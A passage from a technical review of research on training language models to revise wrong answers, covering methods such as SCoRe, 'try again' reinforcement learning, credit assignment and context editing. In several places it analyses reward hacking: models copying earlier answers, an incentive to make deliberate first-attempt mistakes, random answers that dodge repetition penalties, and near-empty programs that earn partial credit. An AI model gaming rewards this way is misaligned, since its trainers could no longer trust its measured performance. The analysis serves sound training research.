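Researchers can test this explanation by supplying the missing practice. Nam and colleagues trained some models with wrong answers already in the context and compared them with models trained by ordinary PPO. After three inserted errors on GPQA's four-option questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% with the special training and 4.0% without it. A simpler strategy than revising its reasoning could explain the higher score. A model that has learned never to choose the option in its context, and guesses among the other three, will be right 33.3% of the time. This strategy would have been very effective by comparison, since the same model scored only 20.7% after ordinary PPO even with no inserted errors.

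The gains also didn't reliably carry over to correcting a model's own errors across repeated attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that to ignore a planted error, the model only has to do what it could already do. A model's own errors tend to come on questions it finds hard, where it also has to find a better answer.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly. They trained models on episodes of up to five attempts, with either "try again" or no message after each wrong answer. The models trained with "try again" did better, even when tested without it. Since both groups had several attempts at each problem, extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

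But practice with rejected answers would help whether the problem was inexperience or copying, because it would also teach a model to stop copying those answers. Its success therefore wouldn't show which of the two was the original cause.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose a model repeats a wrong answer 80% of the time after being told to "try again". To find out why, an experimenter can hide that answer and ask the question afresh. If the model still gives the same answer 80% of the time, narrowing is enough to explain the repetition. If it gives that answer only 30% of the time, copying probably accounts for most of the repetition.

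Researchers have run versions of this test. Hiding earlier answers helped on average in the replay study by Li and colleagues, and hiding the failed program helped the smallest model Verma tested. So rereading earlier work harms at least some models, whether through copying or in some other way. But these tests didn't compare models before and after single-turn training, so they don't show that such training caused the harm.

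A higher temperature should help if the cause is narrowing. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model has three possible single-token answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The chance that a second sample repeats the first answer falls from 0.815 to about 0.51.

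But a higher temperature reduces repetition whatever made the distribution narrow. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 only because that answer is in the context, raising the temperature will reduce repetition just as much as if the 0.9 had another cause. To tell the causes apart, the experimenter has to vary the temperature both with the old answer in the context and without it.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested temperature with the models' old answers visible. The models got up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. All the models levelled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options. With four options, a model that ruled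 out each rejected option would succeed by its fourth attempt.

Raising the temperature step by step and rejecting earlier wrong answers improved the results, but the models still fell short, so too little variety was only part of the problem. Even that part may not have come from training, because most of the models had started at temperature 0, where software always picks the most probable token. With its reasoning trace on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at temperature 1 and levelled off too. Jiang and colleagues looked for a link with overconfidence and ruled it out as the cause.

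The next table gives the result that each explanation predicts:

| Change | Narrowing | Copying | Lack of practice | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the old answer | Little effect | Less repetition | No clear prediction | Yes, on finished models |
| Raise the temperature, old answer visible | Less repetition | Less repetition | No clear prediction | Yes, by Jiang and colleagues |
| Raise the temperature, old answer hidden | Less repetition | Little further benefit | No clear prediction | Not as a test of revision |
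| Train on rejected answers | Helps if the model learns to use feedback | Helps | Helps | Yes, by Liu and colleagues and, with inserted errors, Nam and colleagues |

A training experiment could settle whether narrowing matters. A researcher would train two copies of a model on single answers, keep entropy high in one, and stop both at the same first-answer accuracy. Both copies would then revise the same set of wrong answers. If narrowing weakens revision, the copy with more entropy should correct more of them. Zhu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Song and colleagues have trained models that would suit this comparison, but scored them on independent attempts, with no earlier answer to revise.

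## Training a model to repair its own wrong answers

If a model revises badly because it has had little practice, training can provide that practice. The model learns different things depending on whether it reviews all its answers or only the wrong ones. If it reviews only wrong answers, it never has to keep a right one, and it isn't penalized for changing every answer.

### Imitating corrected answers

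The obvious method is to collect wrong answers followed by right ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways. STaR keeps the conversations in which the model itself turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT builds such conversations artificially, by pairing a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also made a version of each with added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. These are percentages of 500 test problems, with no feedback before the review:

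| Fine-tuning | Right at first | Right after review | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain STaR's training data contained only examples where changing the answer was correct, and after training on it, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. In the other three versions, review raised accuracy by 0 to 1.8 points, almost entirely because the model had become less likely to change its answers. In the last row, review didn't change the result on any problem. The researchers compared the texts and found that the fine-tuned models often returned their first answers with few or no edits. No version corrected more than 5.4%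 of the problems, four more out of 500 than the untrained model.

Recorded corrections also go out of date, because the model makes different errors as it trains. In programming, for example, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, whereas reviewing had raised its accuracy by 3.0 points before Pair-SFT.

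### A good first answer and a copy

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated examples because the model always practises on its current errors. In the simplest version, the model answers, reviews its answer and earns a reward if the second answer is right. When Kumar and colleagues tried this, both answers became more accurate, but the gap in accuracy between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

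The reward allows the model to copy its first answer, because on a training problem a right answer followed by a copy scores the same as a wrong answer followed by a repair. Rewarding both attempts favors copying, because two right answers score 2 and a repair scores 1. Copying is sensible when the first answer is right, but on new problems the model still copies when its first answer is wrong.

Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Echo Trap*, describe the same failure in longer episodes, where a model reflects on its work several times. The model copies its earlier reflections because this preserves the reward. Training then reinforces the copying, and the model stops trying new strategies. The researchers attribute this to how standard GRPO assigns credit. It gives the whole episode one score, so in a successful episode a copied reflection gets as much credit as the step that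 found the answer.

### How SCoRe rewards improvement

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which they designed to discourage a model from simply repeating its first answer when asked to revise it. Papers on later methods still describe how those methods differ from SCoRe. Training has two stages.

The first stage rewards only the second attempt, and penalises the model for changing how it makes the first. Leaving out a small general penalty, the objective is

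$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(y_2)$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's distribution of first answers has moved from that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For mathematics, the researchers set $\beta_2$ to 0.1, ten times the weight of the general penalty. This makes it hard for the model to increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to improve its second.

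The second stage lifts this special penalty and rewards both attempts. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward, equal to $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two attempts' scores. With $\alpha = 2$, the four outcomes earn:

| First answer, then second | First attempt | Second attempt, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
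| Right, wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training credited the first attempt with the total, a wrong answer followed by a repair would earn more than two right answers. A model that always kept its right answers would then gain by making a deliberate mistake whenever it could fix the mistake more than two-thirds of the time. With the multiplier of 10 that Kumar and colleagues used, a repair would total 11 and the threshold would drop to 2 in 11, or 18%. The incentive would be strong, because a mistake on a problem the model can already solve should be easy to fix.

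SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, whatever happens next. Kumar and colleagues mention this rule in an appendix and don't present it as a defence against deliberate mistakes, though it works as one. They also tried counting 80% of the second attempt's reward towards the first, with a multiplier of 1. The first attempt would then have earned 1.8 if both answers were right and 1.6 if it was wrong and the second was right. Deliberate mistakes would still have earned less, and the model went back to copying. They don't report a run in which deliberate mistakes would have earned more.

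The rule also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt's reward can be rewritten as

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1+\alpha)\,r_2 - \alpha\, r_1$$

By the time the model writes its second answer, $r_1$ is fixed, so the last term is the same whichever second answer it writes. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as weighting the second attempt 11 times as heavily as the first. It increases the incentive to repair a wrong answer and the incentive to keep a right one by the same amount.

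### Where SCoRe's gain came from

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. This is the difference between two net changes: review had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and it raised the trained model's by 4.4. The table gives the number of problems out of 500:

| | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
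| Untrained | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Of the 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from repairing more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it repaired rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, but this reflects only six more repairs, along with fewer errors to repair.

Much of the original loss was also avoidable without training. The untrained model lost 11.2 points when the prompt suggested that there might be an error, but only 1.0 point when it used Self-Refine's method of criticising and rewriting its answers. SCoRe's improvement is 5.4 points when measured against Self-Refine.

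The programming results are better evidence of repair. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 13 of its wrong programs before training and 25 after, while the number of correct programs it broke fell from 8 to 5. Its first-answer accuracy was slightly lower after training, so better first answers can't explain the gain.

The model trained with SCoRe also gained more from revising its answers than from generating more fresh ones. Majority voting over 32 fresh answers per problem raised its accuracy by 7.4 points. Voting over 16 answers, each revised once, also used 32 solutions but raised accuracy by 10.5 points. After the first review, accuracy rose only slightly with further reviews and then levelled off. It would have reached about 81% after nine reviews if the repair and breakage rates had stayed constant.

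As a control, Kumar and colleagues trained the same Gemini model with reinforcement learning on its first answers only. Its first-answer accuracy reached 61.8%, higher than SCoRe's 60.0%, and review then lowered it to 59.4%. They present this 2.4-point loss as a failure, which it is compared with SCoRe. But before this training, the model lost 11.2 points on review, so single-answer training made review less harmful. They don't report how many wrong answers the model repaired and how many right answers it broke, so it may have repaired fewer errors than before while breaking far fewer right answers.

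Other control runs show that SCoRe's special parts matter less than the overall approach. Review still raised accuracy by 2.2 points without the first stage and by 2.6 points without the bonus. The full method's lead over these versions was 11 and 9 problems, respectively.

### Training with "try again"

SCoRe trains the model to review its answers without feedback. Liu and colleagues chose an easier setting, in which the model gets up to five attempts at each question and is told "try again" only after a wrong answer. They took the questions from an existing single-turn dataset. Repeating a wrong answer earns no reward here, so the method needs no special first stage.

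In the version with a decaying reward, success on attempt $n$ earns $0.5^n$: 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and about 0.03 on the fifth. A further term penalises repetition:

$$R = 0.5^{\,n} - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of attempts in the episode, $E$ is the number of distinct answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice and then the right one receives a reward of $0.125 - \lambda/3$, or the full 0.125 if the two wrong answers differ. Five identical wrong answers incur a penalty of $0.8\lambda$.

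The reward is meant to teach revision, but because it halves with each further attempt, it also pushes the model to get more questions right the first time. Compared with a constant reward, the decaying reward cut the number of attempts by about 10% with a similar success rate. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model thinks more carefully before each answer. They may be right, but the result is not evidence that the model revises better.

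The repetition penalty also has a weakness, because the model can avoid it with any new answer, including a random guess. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. Some of that rise may have been automatic, because an episode that ends on the first attempt always counts as 100% distinct.

Training with "try again" worked well for small models. On the kind of competition mathematics used in training, five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters solved 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points more of the problems within five attempts than copies that were trained on single questions and made independent attempts. Across all nine question sets, the models trained with "try again" did better than the copies in 39 of 45 comparisons and worse in two. Allowing ten attempts in training was no better than allowing five.

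It is less clear how much of this gain comes from revision. Models trained on several attempts also did better when given only one, so better first answers explain part of it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on MMLU rose from 66.8% to 85.2%, but it would have reached 100% by never repeating a rejected option.

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method without the decay. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with PPO and gave each question a random limit of one to five attempts. The prompt told the model how many attempts remained. A right answer earned +1 on any attempt, and a wrong answer in the correct format cost 0.5. They trained another copy on single answers for comparison. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

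| Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 42.3% | 43.2% | 1.6% |
| Several attempts | 45.6% | 52.5% | 12.7% |

The difference in repair is large, and first-answer accuracy explains it much less easily than it explains the "try again" results. But Chung and colleagues don't report how well the model repaired its errors before either kind of training, so the 1.6% could mean that single-answer training damaged the model's ability to revise, or that the model had never been able to revise. They also don't compare the second attempt with a fresh attempt.

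A repair can be as modest as switching to an answer the model has already considered. In one of their examples, the model considers both 140/3 and 14 in its reasoning and answers 140/3. When the user says this is wrong, the model answers 14.

The apparent benefit for first answers also depends on only a few problems. In a separate table of single-attempt results, the model trained on several attempts scored 1.9 points higher on average than the copy trained on single answers. It led because it solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and four more on another small competition set. On the larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench, it scored 2.0 and 3.6 points lower.

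Neither study measured how often its model changed right answers to wrong ones, and neither trained its model to keep right answers. A model trained this way might abandon right answers whenever a user asks "are you sure?".

### Which attempt gets the credit

In an episode with several attempts, the trainer has to decide how much each attempt contributed to the result. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, worked this out for a model that learns after each attempt whether it was right. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds and $p_2$ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed. The chance of success within two attempts is

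$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Raising $p_1$ by one point raises this chance by $1-p_2$ points, and raising $p_2$ by one point raises it by $1-p_1$ points. If $p_1$ is 0.6 and $p_2$ is 0.5, a one-point improvement on the first attempt raises the chance by 0.5 points, and the same improvement on the second raises it by 0.4 points.

If training scores each attempt only by its own result, improving the first attempt counts as 1 and improving the second as 0.4, because every episode includes a first attempt but only 40% reach a second. This gives the first attempt twice the weight it should have, because the scoring doesn't account for the half of failures that the second attempt would have corrected. The bias grows as the model gets better at repair. Ildiz and colleagues correct it by multiplying the first attempt's weight by the share of second attempts that fail, which they estimate from the group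 of sampled episodes.

The experiment compared three versions of GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One credited every attempt with the episode's final result, so a wrong first answer got credit if the second was right. Another used each attempt's own result, and the third used the corrected weights. On MATH, the corrected version solved the most problems within two attempts, mainly because it repaired more errors. Scoring each attempt by its own result led to the fewest attempts per problem, so a trainer who cares more about limiting attempts than about final success could reasonably prefer it. The MATH curves come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

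The proof that the corrected weights are unbiased assumes that later attempts don't depend on the content of earlier ones. That assumption excludes revision, so the weights are an approximation for a model that uses its failed answers.

One of the paper's artificial tasks tests whether the model uses its failures. The model has to find the shortest route through a small network, and one of two states near the end is a trap. The trap stays in place for both attempts but moves between episodes, so the model can't know in advance which state to avoid. A model that ignores its first attempt when making the second can succeed at most 75% of the time, so a higher rate means it is using its failed attempt. A model that changes route after hitting the trap can succeed every time. Training stalled at about 75%, and the version with corrected weights got past that level earliest.

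Another solution is to compare only revisions of the same answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *MM-ReCoder* to train a model that writes programs to reproduce charts. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 pairs of charts and programs, with one answer per chart. When they showed it the chart its program had drawn and asked for improvements, over 80% of its second programs repeated the first. They report that the model had lost its ability to work over several turns. Single-answer training weakened revision in this case, though the training was imitation, not reinforcement learning.

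They restored some revision by fine-tuning on 7,000 examples of successful corrections, then used reinforcement learning. For each chart, the model wrote one program and eight different revisions of it, which GRPO compared with each other. Since all eight started from the same program, a good first answer gave none of them an advantage, and a revision that copied the program earned credit only if it beat the others. A later stage trained both turns together to improve the programs overall. Du and colleagues propose a tree-structured version of GRPO to counter the Echo Trap. It also aims to identify which reflections improved the result, and they report less copying and better scores.

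Tang and colleagues also found that a model's score can rise after revision because more of its programs run. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's average score rose 0.4 points between its first and second programs, but fell 0.26 points on charts where both programs ran. Their trained model improved both overall and on charts where both of its programs ran.

### Strong answers and weak revisions

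The chart model had learned to answer without learning to revise. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in general-purpose models, calling them strong generators but weak revisers. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct about 1,000 answers to AIME 2024 problems, told it whether each was right, and had it revise them. Revision raised its accuracy by only 1.1 points. After the first phase of their training, revision raised accuracy by 5.0 points, even though the first answers had also improved.

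That phase uses about 6,000 examples. The model answers a question, and a checker marks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the prompt continues with "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over", and the researchers keep the example only if the new answer is right. If the first answer is right, the prompt asks for a rephrasing. The model then learns from its own successful revisions.

This is fine-tuning on corrected examples, which failed with Gemini. The likeliest reason for the different result is that Qwen didn't have to judge its own answers. Gemini had to decide whether to change an answer, and learned to leave it alone. Qwen's prompt made that decision, so it only had to find a better solution. (The models and data differed too.)

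Yinghui He and colleagues also tested the two parts of their training separately. One part taught the model to write a revision from a prompt containing the question and the failed answer. The other taught it to write the whole sequence from the question alone, including the failed answer, the "wait" and the correction. Training on only the first part improved revision but barely improved first answers. Training on only the second improved first answers, but revision stayed weak. So even practice at correcting errors within one continuous answer may carry over poorly to revising a finished one.

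The second phase uses the model's revision skill to improve its first answers. For each new answer, the model acting as reviser sees the answer and its mark, and computes the probability it would now give each token. The model acting as generator learns to match those probabilities without seeing the mark. This roughly halved the length of its answers and raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks to 60.3%, compared with 49.8% before training and 53.1% after GRPO with a matched budget. Revision still added 5.3 points. A model that has already learned to revise can therefore learn to give better first answers without losing its ability to revise.

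Training on written criticism has also mostly produced better first answers. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used criticism only when all eight attempts at a question had failed, a case where GRPO provides no training signal. GPT-4o described the main mistake and suggested how to fix it, and the model made eight new attempts with this advice in its reasoning template. If any attempt succeeded within two such rounds, training used the results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 68.4% on eight benchmarks after this training and 61.2% after ordinary GRPO. When the untrained model supplied the criticism instead of GPT-4o, the average was 65.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on a stronger teacher.

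All these scores are for single attempts without criticism. In training, the model wrote its new attempts from the question and the criticism, not from its failed answers, so it practised using criticism more than revising its own work. Xuancheng Li and colleagues did test revision with GPT-4o's feedback on one set of questions. Their model scored highest after every round, but it was already about six points ahead of the GRPO model on single attempts, so its higher scores don't show that it revised better.

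### Multi-turn training that improved first attempts

The clearest example of training for revision that produced something else comes from formal verification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model had up to four attempts at each problem, and after each failure it was shown its latest program and the verifier's error messages. The reward for success was 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and less on each later attempt.

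The share of unseen problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. That looks like a success for multi-turn training, but the logged attempts tell a different story:

| | Training runs | Validation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs | 800 | 320 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Failed on the first attempt | 558 | 233 |
| Repaired later | 14 | 3 |

The model repaired 3 of 233 failures on the validation problems, or 1.3%. The low repair rate is partly because the problems it failed at first were harder than the rest, but it had three more attempts at each and detailed error messages. In over half of the failed training runs, its later attempts shrank to almost nothing. In one, the first program contained a real loop, but the verifier couldn't prove a condition the loop relied on, and the later attempts left the program empty.

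The average number of attempts fell from 3.86 to 3.14, which Tan takes as a sign that the model used its attempts more efficiently. First-attempt successes alone explain the fall. If 31% of runs succeed on the first attempt and the rest use all four, the average is about 3.07.

The reward may have encouraged the empty programs. A program that compiled but that the verifier couldn't prove earned 0.1, and one that didn't compile earned 0. After a failure, an almost empty program could earn more than a serious attempt with a syntax error. In an earlier experiment, Tan had seen partial credit encourage programs that merely compiled. The thesis gives no repair count from before training, so these figures show that training didn't produce reliable repair but can't show whether it weakened an ability the model already had.

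The model did sometimes repair its own programs. On a problem about finding the largest element of an array, its fourth attempt split the condition it had to prove into two simpler ones, and the program passed. Tan suggests collecting sequences like this, which run from failed attempts to a verified program, and training on them directly. Kumar and colleagues' experience suggests that this would require new examples as the model's errors changed.

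### Choosing a training set-up

A trainer should start from how people will use the model. If a reliable checker will always report failures, as in much programming, "try again" episodes are simple and match the task. If users will question right answers as well as wrong ones, training needs both, and the breakage rate matters as much as the repair rate. Then the trainer has to choose how to score the attempts. Each choice has a typical failure, which shows up in the measurements before anyone reads a transcript:

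| Choice | Possible failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate recorded corrections | The model learns to fix only old errors | Repair rises on the recorded errors and falls on new ones |
| Reward right answers on both attempts | A good first answer and a copy | Both accuracies rise together, and fewer second answers differ from the first |
| Let an improvement bonus reach the first attempt | Deliberate mistakes | First-answer accuracy falls as repairs rise |
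| Ask for revision only after wrong answers | The model changes any answer on request | Breakage rises when the same request follows right answers |
| Pay less for later success | Only first attempts improve | Success within several attempts rises, but the repair rate doesn't |
| Penalise repeated answers | Random variety | More distinct answers but no more repairs than fresh attempts would give |
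| Give partial credit to failed attempts | Nearly empty revisions | Revisions get shorter and earn partial credit but rarely succeed |

Repair rates from before and after training are comparable only on questions that the model misses both times, with fresh attempts as the baseline.

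## Keeping faulty earlier turns from steering the next answer

If a model keeps relying on a bad earlier answer, its developer can train it to give that answer less weight or remove the answer from the context. Training takes more work at the start but leaves conversations intact. Editing the context works even on models the developer can't train, but it can delete something the user later refers to. In most of the evidence, the user adds or corrects facts during the conversation, so the results are mainly about revision after new information.

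### Using the model's answer to the full prompt as a teacher

Xingwu Chen and colleagues, who coined the term "contextual inertia", found that models keep much of their ability to solve a problem when a user reveals it in pieces. Single-attempt accuracy fell by over 20% on average, but the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts fell by less than 7%.

The training method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA), begins by selecting conversations. The researchers split 800 grade-school word problems into pieces and recorded conversations about them. For each conversation, they compared how often the model reached the right answer from the recorded history and from a single prompt containing all the facts. They kept only the conversations where the model did better with the single prompt. For the Qwen models, this left 400 conversations in which the user added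 facts and 100 in which the user corrected them.

The model then reads one of these histories and writes eight final answers, which GRPO compares. Each answer earns

$$R = R_v + \tfrac{1}{8}R_s, \qquad R_s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The anchor, $R_s$, measures how likely the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, would be to produce the answer's $n$ tokens given the full prompt $x_{\text{full}}$ instead of the conversation. The exponent $1/n$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

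In one example, John has two-hour physical therapy sessions twice a week for six weeks, at 125 dollars an hour, so he owes 3,000 dollars. During the conversation, the model invented an insurance policy that paid 80%, and its final answer was 600 dollars. An answer that repeats the invention earns a smaller anchor reward, because a model that had read only the user's facts would be unlikely to mention insurance. After training, given the same history, the model answered 3,000 dollars.

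The anchor's weight is small enough that a right answer always scores above the group's average if any of the eight answers is wrong. When all eight are wrong, the anchor still gives GRPO a training signal, because the answers closest to what the model would write from the full prompt score highest.

These are the percentages of mathematics problems solved, with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only right answers, for comparison:

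| Model | Facts added: untrained | GRPO | RLSTA | Facts corrected: untrained | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Ordinary GRPO on the same histories produced at least half of the gain for every model, so training on the right conversations matters more than the anchor. The anchor added 4 to 8 points when the user added facts. When the user corrected facts, which is closer to revision, its effect ranged from −1.4 to +2.0 points.

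A model could also do well on these tests by ignoring everything it had said before. Two checks suggest that RLSTA didn't teach this. In conversations where the untrained model had finished with a correct answer, the trained models' final answers still resembled their earlier work, and the resemblance was weaker in the other conversations. When summarising long documents over several turns, three models improved and the fourth hardly changed. But the researchers didn't test whether the trained models abandon right answers more readily when a user objects without giving new facts.

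RLSTA also worked about as well without $R_v$, which could make it useful where nobody can mark the answers. But that result still depended on marked answers, because the researchers used them to select the conversations. Without the selection, scores were lower, and the version with only the anchor did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

This method uses the model's skill at first answers to teach it to revise. The model's accuracy on the full prompt roughly limits what it can learn to do in the conversation, so training that improves first answers could raise that limit. The method also did little harm to first answers, with accuracy on single prompts changing by between −0.9% and +3.3% across the models tested.

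Another solution is to train a model to wait to answer until it has enough facts. On four types of task, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained this way kept 76.4% of its single-prompt performance, compared with 74.4% after RLSTA and 54.6% without either kind of training. This training doesn't help when the user's first message looks complete but contains a mistake, because nothing prompts the model to wait.

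### Matching the teacher token by token

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use the same kind of teacher in a method they call canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD). A frozen copy of the model reads the full prompt $c$, while the copy in training reads the split conversation $h$ and writes a final answer. At each token of that answer, both copies give probabilities for what should come next, and training minimises the average difference:

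$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

RLSTA gives the whole answer one score, but this loss differs from word to word, so it can be used to find the exact word where the conversation misled the model. In the therapy example, the loss would be largest where the model was about to write "insurance" and the frozen copy was not. Training applies the loss only to the final answer, because a model that had seen only three of the five facts shouldn't learn to answer as if it had seen all five.

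The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 mathematics conversations and tested it on mathematics and five other types of task. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Mathematics, one prompt | Mathematics, split | Other tasks, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 66.0 | 36.8 |
| Imitating final answers | 93.2 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| GRPO | 91.3 | 74.8 | 35.0 |
| CCOPD | 90.3 | 82.5 | 49.7 |

CCOPD recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost when mathematics problems were split across turns, without lowering accuracy on single prompts. Its lead over plain imitation was smaller on the other tasks, where imitation gained 9.2 points, compared with 12.9 for CCOPD. The mathematics gains also varied between models, and were only 1.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

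A more capable teacher didn't help. Qwen3-14B solves these problems better than the 8B model when each is given in one prompt, but the 8B model reached only 69.9% on split mathematics with the larger model as its teacher. Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher's compatibility with the student matters more than its extra knowledge.

In another test, the models received complete mathematics problems with a wrong solution inserted in the assistant's turn. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 33.0% without CCOPD training, but only from 90.3% to 89.3% with it. This resistance is impressive because CCOPD had trained the model on its own conversations, not on inserted solutions. But the test included no useful earlier solutions, so a model that ignored every earlier solution would have done just as well.

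Comparing training with editing the context is more useful to a developer. Resetting the conversation before the final answer raised the untrained model's accuracy on split mathematics from 66.0% to 72.8%, less than half the gain from training. Training raised accuracy to 82.5%, but resetting the conversation with the trained model lowered it to 79.6%. The scores are consistent with a test of 103 problems, so that drop is about three problems and may be due to chance.

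### Resisting an error and solving a failed problem

Nam and colleagues trained models with wrong answers already in the conversation. Accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary PPO when the wrong answers were in the assistant's turns, and 60% higher when the user suggested them. These are relative gains, averaged over three small models and six sets of questions.

The 60% average gain is partly based on the doubtful score of 14.4% for Qwen2.5 3B after ordinary PPO. If that score had stayed at its untrained level of 71.6%, the average gain would be about 46%. The gains were also uneven. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, improved a great deal on questions about people's thoughts and motives but not on science and general knowledge.

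The benefit mostly disappeared when the earlier mistakes were the models' own. Given three successive attempts with no inserted errors, models trained on inserted errors scored 0 to 2 points higher than those trained with ordinary PPO in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on GPQA, which solved 34.9% of the questions after training on inserted errors and 26.8% after ordinary PPO.

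Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 questions and never solves the other 20. Inserting a wrong answer into every conversation lowers its score to 50. If the model learns to ignore the inserted answers completely, its score returns to 80, a relative gain of 60%. But its own wrong answers are all on the 20 questions it can't solve, so ignoring those answers and trying again still fails, and its repair rate stays at zero.

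Fixing those failures would take something more, such as a new method, a fact the model lacked or a clue from the failed attempt. RLSTA and CCOPD have the same limit because their teacher is the model itself. RLSTA's selection step also removes any problem the model can't solve from a full prompt.

Real errors also include chance failures on questions the model usually gets right. The more of these there are, the more resistance helps.

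### Omitting or summarising the model's turns

Asking a model to disregard earlier text is the easiest remedy, but it works poorly. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and question set on conversations that contained a user's false claim. When the user withdrew the claim, or a system message told the model to start afresh, performance recovered in only 2 of the 14. Deleting the false part of the conversation restored performance in all 14, and replacing that part with a neutral summary restored it in 11.

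Summaries are less reliable when the model itself made the error, because a faithful summary of a wrong answer still contains that answer. In one experiment in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, a language model faithfully summarized the conversation as a user revealed a database task in pieces. Accuracy was 53.3% with the summaries and 56.1% with the full history. In 340 summaries, the model never pointed out an error by the assistant.

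Summaries also lose detail. If a user asks the model to fix the third line of a program, the model can't do so when the earlier turns have been omitted or reduced to a one-sentence summary. Keeping only the latest exchange works only if that exchange contains the program.

Jenny Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide, before each reply, whether to keep or omit the model's earlier answers. The filter is a simple classifier that estimates the probability $P$ that a judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. It uses the number of turns so far, the length of the history, the type of request, and numerical representations of the texts. It keeps the history if

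$$P - \lambda\,\frac{l}{\bar{l}} \ge \tau$$

where $l$ is the length of the model's earlier answers in tokens, $\bar{l}$ is the average length, and the developer chooses $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to set how much saving tokens matters.
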